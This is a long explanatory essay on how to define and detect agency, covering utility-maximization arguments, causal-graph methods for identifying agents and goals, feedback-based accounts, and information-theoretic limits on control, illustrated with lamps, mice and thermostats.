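A system that follows $\pi$ is certain to get a utility of 1, and no history has a higher utility, so by the third premise the system maximizes $U_\pi$. Since $\pi$ could be any policy, every system maximizes some utility function.

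The argument is valid and doesn't depend on the dynamics. Putting the switch up has the same value under $U_\pi$ whatever the switch does, so a system with this utility function has nothing to learn about its environment. A simpler version of the argument gives every history the same utility, so that all policies tie for best. Some versions of the axioms rule out this constant utility function by requiring the agent to prefer at least one option to another, but $U_\pi$ meets that requirement. Avoiding the conclusion means rejecting a premise or requiring more of an agent than maximization.

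### Coarser outcomes and simpler functions

One option is to reject the first premise and restrict what counts as an outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over home because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. If the outcomes are the three destinations, his preferences are circular and no utility function fits them. But staying home is cowardly only if he does it to avoid the mountains. If staying home to avoid the mountains and staying home to avoid Rome count as different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular.

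This seems a fair way to treat Maurice, but it seems like cheating to make "the switch is up" an outcome so that the fixed machine can prefer it. We judge the two cases differently because of our opinion about what it is reasonable to care about, and a definition of agency that relies on this opinion assumes part of what it was meant to explain.

Savage's own framework requires every outcome to be achievable in every state. A complete history that includes straight wiring cannot be an outcome, because no act could bring it about in a crossed room. This blocks the construction of $U_\pi$ on complete histories. But Savage also requires an outcome to be worth the same in every state, and the two requirements can conflict. A bathing suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts, so the outcome has to be "a bathing suit at the beach". There must then be an act that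 delivers this outcome even if everyone goes to play tennis.

Suppose we decide that the outcome is the lamp's final state. This excludes the coin machine, as before, but the fixed machine is harder to exclude, because restricting the outcomes does not restrict the beliefs that an observer may attribute to a system. If the observer treats the machine as an agent that prefers the lamp lit and is certain that the wiring is straight, then putting the switch up maximizes its expected utility.

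One could also reject the second premise and accept only simple utility functions. Simplicity alone doesn't exclude the rock, since "stay still" is a very simple preference. Yudkowsky's requirement is better because the preference must be shorter to describe than the behaviour itself. This excludes the rock, since "it prefers to stay still" is no shorter than "it stays still".

But this comparison does not favour preferences in small cases. If the aiming machine has set the switches of twenty randomly wired lamps, listing the switches' final positions takes 20 bits. Anyone who knows the wiring can replace the list with "all the lamps are on", or with "up if straight, down if crossed", which is about as short and does not mention a goal. A goal shortens the description only when the goal is simple and the rule for reaching it is complicated, as in chess. And if the observer has recorded the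 coin tosses, "the lamp matches the coin" compresses the coin machine's behaviour just as well, so this test does not distinguish the two machines.

### Money as a measuring stick

A third reply is that the system must avoid wasting some resource, as well as maximize. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a simple example. A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and the customer accepts each time. The customer ends up with a mushroom slice again and one penny less.

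Wentworth argues that money keeps this example from being trivial. Money can measure preferences because more of it is better, all else equal, and because amounts of it add up. If a customer pays for a series of topping changes that ends where it began, either no utility function over toppings fits the behaviour or the customer does not value money. The customer might still have a preference about the history of topping changes, but that is not a preference over the toppings themselves. On this approach, a system prefers X to Y if it spends such a resource to get from Y to X.

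This works well for the lamp if the resource is battery charge. Suppose the machines run repeatedly in the same room, and each movement of the switch uses some charge. The aiming machine lights the lamp once and leaves it on. The coin machine switches the lamp on or off whenever the toss differs from the last one. After heads, tails and heads, the lamp is lit, as it was after the first toss, but the battery is lower. No utility function over lamp states fits this behaviour if charge has value. A resting rock uses no charge, so it shows no preference.

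The problem is that someone had to choose battery charge as the measuring stick. Wentworth asks what program we could run on a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics to identify the resources in it. We normally call money and energy resources because they are useful for a wide range of goals, but this presupposes agents that have goals. If we choose potential energy as the measuring stick, a rock that rolls downhill uses some to get from the hilltop to the valley, and never uses any to go round in a circle. It would then count as consistently preferring low ground. We can't exclude the rock by physics alone, because nothing in the physics determines whether potential energy is a resource for it.

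A reader of Wentworth's post raised a related problem, using the example of someone who understands the world extremely well and is about to start a project, but has no money or contacts. This person is likely to succeed by gradually turning understanding into resources and then into results. The reader doubted that there is a clear line between understanding, resources and results. If understanding is a resource, it is an awkward one to measure with, because using it does not use it up and a second copy of the same knowledge adds little. If it is not a resource, the measure leaves out the source of this person's power.

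### Does avoiding waste require a utility function?

Yudkowsky believes that, where the resource is obvious, an agent that avoids waste must behave as if it had consistent utilities, and that this link between waste and utility is very general. For example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better to make no trades. Her strategy is dominated, meaning another strategy would have left her with more of something she values and no less of anything else. Her trades do not fit any constant exchange rate between apples and oranges.

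The same point applies to Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he succeeds, he must, at least roughly, be buying every option below some price per life and rejecting every option above it. Otherwise, he could save more people by moving money from a worse option to a better one. Yudkowsky adds that Robert may never think of a price. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and there are none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

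Yudkowsky presents such cases as members of a large family of coherence theorems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that none of the theorems people usually cite establishes the claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive utilities from axioms without reference to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that are sure to lose, but the arguments constrain degrees of belief, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

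Thornley mainly challenges the completeness axiom. An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

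The standard argument against gaps is that they lead to waste. The agent has the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album, which it doesn't regard as worse. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, which it also doesn't regard as worse. It has now lost a dollar. Thornley points out that nothing forced the agent to make both swaps. It could follow the rule of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone. He shows that this rule prevents all such losses and never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan backwards from the last one. In 2022 Johan Gustafsson published arguments from sure loss for each of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but his arguments for the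 axioms other than completeness assume completeness.

Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. The best reply on Yudkowsky's side uses the hospital example instead. Suppose Robert has no view about how many old people's lives are worth one child's, so he has a preferential gap. He can still avoid waste each year by spending so that he could not save more people of one age without saving fewer of the other. If the options are small, each year's spending then fits some exchange rate, but the rates may differ between years. Suppose he could have saved five more old people in the first year by giving up one child, and one more child in the second year by giving up two old people. If he had done both, he would have saved three more old people and the same number of children. If he had been able to foresee both years, he would have needed to use the same rate in each to avoid waste. More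 generally, an agent that avoids waste over everything it can plan for will look like a utility maximizer over that whole period, whether or not its preferences are complete. Even the agent that refuses the egg behaves as if it ranked the album at least as high as the egg with the dollar.

This reply supports the behavioural claim but little else. Robert's exchange rate results from his decision not to waste money, and many other rates would have served equally well. Putting one more old person's life at stake would not have settled his choice, so he was never indifferent. An observer who knew all his preferences could not have predicted the rate. He acts as if he had a utility function, but the function doesn't explain his actions.

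### The deluded maximizer

Herrmann, Lopez-Wild, Demski and Kumar point out that an agent with complete and consistent preferences can still reliably fail if it is deluded about the world.

For example, suppose a machine assigns utility 1 to a lit lamp and 0 to a dark one, and estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the wiring is crossed. After putting the switch up, it could check the lamp and correct the switch if necessary, but checking would use battery charge worth 0.001 in utility. Since the check would gain only 0.000001 on average, the machine puts the switch up without checking the lamp.

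The machine reasons correctly. Its preferences satisfy all the axioms, and its strategy is not dominated, because checking would leave it worse off in every straight-wired room. But its lamp stays dark in every crossed room. When the two wirings are equally likely, it lights half the lamps, as the fixed machine does, and in a building where all the rooms are crossed it lights none. A visitor watching its switch could not tell it apart from the fixed machine.

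The Complete Class Theorem implies that this problem is general. If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, its policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some positive probabilities. Any positive probabilities qualify, however far from the truth, so coherence places almost no limit on how wrong an agent can be about what its actions do.

A defender of the preference-based definition could say that nothing selected the deluded machine's action for its outcome, because in a crossed room the outcome is darkness. Whether this works depends on what "outcome" means. If it means the result the machine expects, the machine is an agent, but its preference for light does not explain what happens to the lamp. If it means the actual result, a machine that selects actions for their outcomes under both wirings must choose a different position under each. The definition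 would then explain successful steering, but only by requiring the machine's actions to depend on the dynamics as well as its preferences.

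## Defining an agent by its response to what its actions do

Any machine that lights the lamp in every room has to set the switch differently under the two wirings. Kenton and colleagues define agents by this kind of dependence, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as systems that are moved by reasons. For example, a firm chooses a price because it expects it to bring in the most profit, and would choose another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

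The condition "if it learned" means that an agent must be ready to use knowledge of what its actions do, but it can still be wrong about the world. The deluded machine is almost certain that the wiring is straight, so it leaves the switch up when someone crosses the wires. It still qualifies as an agent, because it would put the switch down if a technician convinced it that the wires were crossed. The fixed machine does not qualify, because it has no way to receive the message.

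Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed recognising an agent by whether referring to an objective shortens the description of its behaviour, much as Yudkowsky had suggested. Kenton and colleagues object that a single choice between two actions is too short to compress, and that a system that succeeds by accident may pass because the test uses only what the system actually does. Changing the world and checking whether the system responds avoids both problems.

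### Adding the rules to a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. An experimenter tests for an arrow by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside instead of waiting for it to vary.

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its position ($X$) matches its choice only with probability $p = 0.75$. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. The last variable, $U$, is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is $D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

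$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Changing $q$ to 0.1 swaps these numbers, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

The ordinary graph can't represent that last fact, because $q$ is part of the rule that connects $X$ to $U$ and not a variable in the graph. A mechanised causal graph therefore adds a second node for each variable, which represents the rule that sets it. Here the new nodes are the mouse's policy ($\tilde{D}$), the slipperiness of the ice ($\tilde{X}$) and the placing of the cheese ($\tilde{U}$). Arrows can also run between these rules. An arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ means that changing where the cheese tends to be changes the mouse's policy.

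Intervening on a variable and intervening on its rule differ in timing. If experimenters push the mouse to the left in one trial, after it has settled on a policy, it has no chance to adapt, but if they change the ice in every trial, it can learn to. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which develops these graphs for games with several players, likewise treats a change made before the players choose their policies as a change to a rule, and a later one as a change to a variable.

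### From experiments to labels

The procedure for finding agents takes a list of variables and rules and works as follows.

1. Find the arrows. Hold everything fixed except two nodes, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the distribution of the other changes.
2. For each arrow from the rule for $W$ to the rule for $V$, cut $W$ off from everything it directly affects, and vary its rule again. The rule for $V$ must still respond. If it does, $W$ matters for its own sake and not just for what it leads to.
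3. Cut $V$ off from everything it directly affects. The rule for $V$ must now stop responding. If it does, $V$ was responding because of its effects.
4. Where an arrow passes both tests, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Decisions and utilities joined by such arrows belong to the same agent.

In the mouse example, the arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ passes. Nothing is downstream of the cheese, so step 2 changes nothing. If the mouse's choice no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ fails step 2, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice when its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore labels the mouse's choice a decision and the cheese a utility, while the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese.

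The result is a game graph, the kind of diagram that decision theorists draw when they already know who is deciding and what for. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents maximize expected utility after any change to the rules.
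- When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
- Only the rules for decisions respond in the way that steps 2 and 3 test for.
- The experimenter can give any variable any deterministic rule.

Under these assumptions, one can convert a game graph into a mechanised graph and back without losing anything. Converting a mechanised graph into a game graph and back is lossless only if, in addition, decision rules are the only rules that respond to other rules. A game graph cannot record other links between rules, and these can matter. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that chooses content by predicting clicks from a model of the user. An earlier game graph suggested that such a system had no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But if engineers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how content influences users changes the model's predictions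 and therefore the system's policy.

The first assumption is the most restrictive. If a person and a robot share a utility, the procedure attributes all their decisions to one agent. It also fails to detect a player whose choice raises its own utility only by changing another player's policy.

### Rewiring the lamp

In the lamp example, the variables are the switch's final position and the lamp's final state, and the wiring is the rule for the lamp. When an experimenter crosses the wires, the fixed machine still leaves the switch up, but the aiming machine now leaves it down.

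Although the aiming machine runs the same program in both rooms, its rule for the final position changes with the wiring if we leave its trial out of the graph. Kenton and colleagues do this in a similar case, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They leave out the early rounds, so whatever the program learned in them appears as an arrow from the payoff rule to the choice rule.

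Step 3 can give different verdicts on two machines that differ only in what they do when the switch doesn't work. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the lamp from the switch, so that the lamp is either permanently lit or permanently dark. The short rule "up, and if the lamp stays dark, down" leaves the switch up if the lamp is lit and down if it is dark. The switch's final position still varies with the lamp even though it no longer affects the lamp, so the procedure doesn't label it a decision. An aiming machine that returns the switch to "up" whenever neither position helps would pass. The short rule violates the assumption about equally good policies, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it is hard to see why this should disqualify it as an agent.

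For the coin machine, the verdict depends on whether the coin is among the variables.

| Machine | Rule changes with the wiring, coin left out | Rule changes with the wiring, coin included |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | No |
| Aiming | Yes | Yes |
| Coin | No | Yes |

As before, an observer who leaves out the coin sees no dependence on the wiring. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) gives the same case in abstract form, where an input of 0 or 1 flips if a fair coin lands heads. The result has zero mutual information with the input, so knowing the result doesn't help us guess the input. But if the coin's outcome is held fixed, changing the input always changes the result.

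Including the coin seems right, because leaving it out hides the dependence without removing it. But nothing in the procedure would lead an experimenter to look for a coin, and a machine with a hidden source of randomness would seem to ignore the wiring no matter how many trials the experimenter ran.

### The thermostat and its designer

Kenton and colleagues give two verdicts on the thermostat, one that considers the process that created it and one that doesn't, and a graph makes both more precise. We can draw the graph with or without a node for the designer's blueprint, and in each case suppose that the heater is altered so that it cools the room.

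| When the heater changes | Blueprint in the graph | What the procedure labels a decision |
|---|---|---|
| After the thermostat is finished | Yes or no | Nothing |
| Before the design, with the designer's knowledge | Yes | The blueprint |
| Before the design, with the designer's knowledge | No | The thermostat's output |

The last row may be surprising, since it classifies the thermostat's output as a decision although the designer did the adapting. Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for a thermometer. If the graph omits the blueprint, the designer's response appears as a change in the instrument's rule. Whether the thermostat's output counts as a decision therefore depends less on whether the designer has a node than on whether the change comes early enough for the designer to respond.

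The same applies to trained and evolved systems. Reinforcement learning adjusts a program's policy according to the rewards it receives. Most programs trained this way would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A reader of their post summarising the paper asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the researchers replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution.

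This reply is consistent, but it lets an object count as an agent because its designer would have made it differently in other circumstances. The fixed machine's builder would have chosen "down" if crossed wiring were the norm, and a bottle cap's designer would have made it wider for a wider bottle. Neither object adapts to anything itself, though each belongs to a larger system that does. In the same exchange, the author proposed studying "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning, retraining or re-evolving them. Humans would qualify, but an ant would probably fall just short.

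One could also measure how quickly a system adapts. In a post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who puts on a coat when it gets cold with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. Both respond to the cold, but on very different timescales. Measuring speed removes the need for a single verdict on whether something is an agent, though one must still say which system is adapting, the individual or the species.

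### Feedback

Flint comes close to this definition in *Feedback is central to agency*. He describes an agent as a device that responds to the consequences of its own behaviour, so that the device and its surroundings move towards a target in many different environments. A car that follows a fixed list of turns can reach one destination along a known route. If other vehicles are in unpredictable places, it needs sensors to adjust its course.

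By this standard, a thermostat is an adaptive system, because it turns on the heater in response to the temperature that its earlier actions helped to produce. If the heater were reversed so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still respond to the temperature, but it would drive the room away from the target. Feedback about the state of the room is enough to reach the target only while the heater's effect keeps the same direction. Unlike Flint's account, Kenton and colleagues' definition requires the system to respond to a change in that effect.

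Flint considers a more powerful kind of car, which simulates many plans before following one. The search moves towards a good plan while the car moves towards its destination, so one feedback loop runs inside another. Engineers usually make the car work out what is around it before it plans. If it did both at once, it would have to search every combination of a hypothesis about the road and a plan of action. With 1,000 of each, that would be a million combinations. The car would also have to store all its past sensor data and repeat many of the same calculations.

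Flint concludes that beliefs are a by-product of dividing the work in this way. If he is right, a definition of agency should look for the loop and not for stored beliefs. His best example is again the tree, which grows less where something blocks the light and adjusts its roots if its water source moves. As far as anyone knows, it does all this without searching through plans. (Whether one could recover a world model from its behaviour is a separate question.)

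### The weather forecaster

A weather forecaster's output also changes with the dynamics. If west winds stopped bringing rain, a good forecaster would soon stop predicting rain when the wind blew from the west. If responding to the dynamics were enough for agency, the forecaster would count as an agent even though its forecasts have no effect on the weather.

The definition's exact wording avoids this because it covers only changes in what the system's own actions do. Step 3 applies this requirement. The forecaster still responds to changes in the weather after the experimenter cuts the forecast off from everything it affects, so the arrow from the weather's rule to the forecaster's rule fails the test.

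The forecaster counts as an agent again if the graph includes the accuracy of the forecast, which the forecast does affect. Suppose an employer starts paying for forecasts in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. A forecaster who wants the money will change the numbers, and the procedure will label the forecast a decision and its accuracy a utility. Some reinforcement learning systems include a critic, a component that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues similarly treat the critic's prediction as a decision that aims at accuracy.

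This is reasonable, because such a forecaster does steer the match between forecast and weather. The counterexample therefore defeats only a loose version of the definition. But the question of whether the forecaster is an agent also has no answer until someone specifies the outcomes in question.

### Which nodes are rules?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic difficulty. To apply the procedure, one must already know which nodes are variables and which are rules, but Kenton and colleagues don't define the difference. Redrawing the mouse example with the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes leaves the causal structure essentially the same, yet the procedure finds an agent only in the version with rule nodes.

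The best available answer is to consider repeated trials, as Kenton and colleagues do for the program with unknown payoffs. Anything that varies from trial to trial is a variable, and the rest belongs to the rules. This works for the mouse, but as a reader of the 2022 post pointed out, it is less clear for a person who changes policy in response to a single event.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the distinction by asking how well a goal predicts behaviour. They suppose that a system pursues some utility function with varying competence, find the level of competence that best predicts its actions, and measure how much better this prediction is than a random guess. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and the mouse can see it, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. This score varies by degree, whereas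 the procedure gives only yes or no.

But this measure gives up what made the original definition useful. In a building where every room has straight wiring, the fixed machine always lights the lamp, so it gets the full score of 1 bit, as the aiming machine does. Someone would have to cross the wires to tell the two machines apart. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not hold outside the conditions in which it is applied, and suggest that combining it with interventions might help.

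### Adapting to what end?

The most serious objection is that this definition still seems to presuppose preferences, because adapting means changing to suit some end. A mouse that began running in circles when the cheese was moved would have changed its policy, but we would hardly say that it had adapted. The procedure also labels some variables as utilities, and the proof that it works assumes that agents maximize expected utility.

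Some later versions of the definition explicitly include a goal. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) require that a system adapt in ways that maintain or improve its performance towards an objective. They require that it choose its own means, but not that it choose its own goals. MacDermott and colleagues write in their post that agents act as if they had preferences, and that these preferences drive their behaviour.

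The reply is that the experimenter infers the agent's goal from its response rather than assuming it beforehand. In the post's example, Mr Jones waters his lawn. If someone replaces the grass with a type that needs less water and he then waters it less, this is evidence that he was watering for the sake of the grass. If he carries on as before, he may just like running the sprinkler.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to separate intended results from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another action that was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed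 anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

This definition improves on choosing a utility function to fit past behaviour. We can test the claim that the fixed machine prefers raised switches by reversing the linkage between its arm and the switch, so that pushing up moves the switch down. A machine that wanted the switch raised, and knew of the change, would push the other way. The fixed machine makes the same movement as before, so the experiment doesn't support the claim. The rock's supposed preference for lying still also gets no support, because the action and the outcome are the same thing, so there is no connection between them to alter.

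However, the reply shows only how to identify a system's goal, if it has one. Ward and colleagues prove that intentions inferred from behaviour match those in the agent's own beliefs and utilities if the agent behaves optimally under every relevant change and adapts only to gain utility. A system could respond to the dynamics without meeting either condition.

The two-state lamp makes this hard to see, because any rule that depends on the wiring and nothing else leaves the lamp in the same state in both rooms. Suppose instead that the lamp can be red, green or blue, and that the switch has three positions. There are six possible wirings, each of which gives every position a different colour. A machine that knows the wiring can follow any of $3^6 = 729$ rules for choosing a position. Three of these ignore the wiring. Another 189 always avoid at least one colour, so a preference against that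 colour would explain them. The remaining 537 respond to the wiring but produce every colour under some wiring or other. Since all three colours are always available, no ranking of the colours explains these rules unless all three are tied. (A ranking of combinations of wiring and colour would fit, but some such ranking fits any rule.)

A system can therefore respond to what its actions do without pursuing an end, at least among the outcomes the observer has chosen. The procedure could still label the lamp a utility for a machine that followed one of the 537 rules, if the machine always left the switch in the same position when the lamp was disconnected. It could also do so for the coin machine, although that machine leaves the lamp dark as often as lit. In these cases, "utility" means only that the system's policy responds to how its actions affect the lamp. The label implies a preference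 only if we assume that the system is maximizing something. Without that assumption, the definition depends only on knowledge, but Kenton and colleagues' theorems no longer apply.

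## How much a controller must know about the current state

Kenton and colleagues' procedure shows whether a system responds to what its actions do, but not how much the system knows. Information theory measures knowledge of the current state in bits, and relates the number of bits a controller's action carries about that state to how predictable the controller can make the result.

### Entropy and mutual information

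If a variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.469 bits if the lamp has a 90% chance of being on, and to 0 if it is certain to be on.

The mutual information between $X$ and an action $A$ is the amount by which learning the action reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

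$$I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X|A)$$

Here $H(X|A)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows the action $A$. *When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* gives the example of a computer that picks a string of five binary digits at random, so $H(X) = 5$. A player who has seen only the first two digits types those two, followed by 111. Anyone who sees the player type 10111 can infer that the computer's string begins with 10, which leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The action and the string therefore share 2 bits of information.

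This measure counts only the information that affects the action. A player who saw all five digits but typed 11111 every time would share no bits with the computer.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller can do with such information. They gave a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). The environment starts in state $X$, the controller takes action $A$, and the environment ends in state $X'$. A blind controller has no sensor, so its action can't depend on $X$, although it may act at random. For any controller,

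$$H(X) - H(X') \le \Delta_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A)$$

The baseline $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction in entropy that a blind controller with the same possible actions could achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information that a controller has about the state adds at most one bit to this baseline.

The proof considers one action at a time. In the runs where a sensing controller takes action $a$, it does exactly what a blind controller that always takes $a$ would do. The entropy within those runs therefore falls by at most $\Delta_{\text{blind}}$. Averaging over the actions gives

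$$H(X|A) - H(X'|A) \le \Delta_{\text{blind}}$$

Someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so $H(X') \ge H(X'|A)$. Therefore

$$H(X) - H(X') \le H(X) - H(X'|A) \le H(X) - H(X|A) + \Delta_{\text{blind}}$$

and $H(X) - H(X|A)$ is the mutual information.

The baseline has to allow any starting distribution because the runs that share an action have their own starting distribution. The 2004 paper spells this out, unlike the 2000 paper. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, shows why it matters with a game. If the player types the computer's string, the output is 00000. Otherwise, it is one of the other 31 strings at random.

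Suppose the computer's string is one of two, with equal probability. A player who knows which one it is uses 1 bit of information and removes the 1 bit of uncertainty. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, which leaves about 3.5 bits of uncertainty, 2.5 more than at the start. If the baseline were −2.5 bits, the theorem would wrongly limit the informed player to −1.5 bits. The correct baseline is 0, because when the string is certain from the start, a blind player can type it every time, adding no uncertainty.

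### A lamp with a toggle button

In a variant of the lamp example, the wiring is known and the lamp starts on or off with equal chance. The machine can either press a button that toggles the lamp or do nothing. Touchette and Lloyd use an abstract version of this example, in which a controller can flip a bit or leave it unchanged.

A blind machine can't reduce the entropy, because toggling only swaps the two states, so the baseline reduction is 0. A machine with a perfect sensor presses the button only when the lamp is off, so the lamp always ends on. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the lamp ends off 10% of the time.

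| Machine | Information used (bits) | Entropy at the end (bits) | Reduction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Perfect sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensor always wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect sensor, lamp set to match a coin | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the reduction in entropy equals the information used. The machine whose sensor is always wrong always leaves its lamp off, yet it reduces entropy as much as the machine with the perfect sensor. Entropy measures only how predictable the final state is, so the theorem doesn't require the controller to prefer any state.

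The last row is a version of the coin machine, whose knowledge is again visible only if the observer records the coin. Recording it changes both the information and the reduction from 0 to 1 bit, and the theorem holds either way.

Information doesn't always produce a reduction. Suppose the lamp starts on nine times in ten and the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. When the sensor reads "off", the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, so pressing the button doesn't help. The machine's action carries 0.211 bits about the lamp's initial state, but the lamp still ends on nine times in ten, just as it would without the machine.

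### When the environment does the work

Suppose the machine also has a second button that turns the lamp on regardless of its current state. A blind machine can press this button every time and reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0 without any information about the lamp's state. (Touchette and Lloyd point out that physical entropy must then rise by at least as much elsewhere.) The baseline is now 1 bit, which is also the most entropy the lamp can lose, so no drop in its entropy could show that a machine with this button had used a sensor.

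*When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* makes the same point with earplugs, which block noise without any information about it. But noise-cancelling headphones have to detect the incoming sound to produce its inverse.

In other environments the baseline is negative. Small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a controller needs information just to keep uncertainty from increasing. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a standard method for controlling the logistic map, a simple equation with chaotic behaviour. In one of their cases, uncertainty grows by about 0.59 bits per step, so the theorem implies that the controller can't hold the quantity within an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the smallest interval its sensor can distinguish. The simulated controller came close to this limit with a sensor that rounded its readings.

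An observer can also use the theorem in reverse, to infer from a controller's results how much it must have known. *Proof Explained* does this for a gentler version of the string game, in which a wrong guess leaves the computer's string unchanged and the baseline is 1 bit. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. Subtracting the baseline from this reduction shows that the player used at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually used 4. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player removes all 4 bits of entropy, and the observer can raise the estimate to at least 3. In the harsher version, where a wrong guess produces a random string, the same experiment gives exactly 4.

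The theorem can show that a controller must have information about the state, but the strength of the conclusion depends on the environment and on the starting states the observer tries. The observer also needs to know the dynamics, since they determine the baseline.

### From entropy to expected utility

*Proof Explained* suggests looking for a version of the theorem that uses expected utility instead of entropy. People discussing the proof noticed that the direct translation is true but useless. A policy's expected gain is an average over the combinations of starting state and action that occur, so it can't exceed the gain from the best combination. A blind policy that always takes the action in that combination can gain at least as much, if we can choose the starting state.

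For example, suppose a lamp is worth 1 when on and 0 when off. A blind machine that always toggles the lamp gains 1 if the lamp starts off. The baseline is then 1, and no machine can gain more, however good its sensor. This doesn't happen with entropy, because a starting state that is certain has no entropy to remove.

Information does help if the starting distribution is fixed. When the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, a blind machine with only the toggle button gains nothing on average, and a machine with a perfect sensor gains 0.5. We can then ask how little information a machine needs to reach a given expected utility $u$. Daniel Polani and colleagues call this quantity relevant information:

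$$\min_{\text{policies}} I(X;A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[U] \ge u$$

For the toggle lamp, the relevant information is 1 bit minus the entropy of a lamp that is on with the required probability. Lighting it 75% of the time takes at least 0.19 bits, 90% takes 0.53 bits, and 100% takes 1 bit. Going from 90% to 100% takes almost as much information as going from 50% to 90%. If the machine also has the button that turns the lamp on, the relevant information is 0 for every required probability.

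Van Dijk's doctoral thesis, *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (2013), applies the idea to an agent that moves one cell at a time on a 7 by 14 grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, and the reward is worth less the longer it takes. To do as well as possible, the agent needs 0.35 bits per step if the goal is in the north-west corner and 1.19 bits per step if it is in the centre.

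The corner is easier because an agent that moves north or west at random will get there eventually, since the walls stop it from going too far. Using no information, it achieves an expected utility of 0.67. With the goal in the centre, a blind agent can only wander, and achieves 0.13. (Van Dijk found these figures with an algorithm that had no proof of convergence, and they depend on his assumption that every cell is equally likely.)

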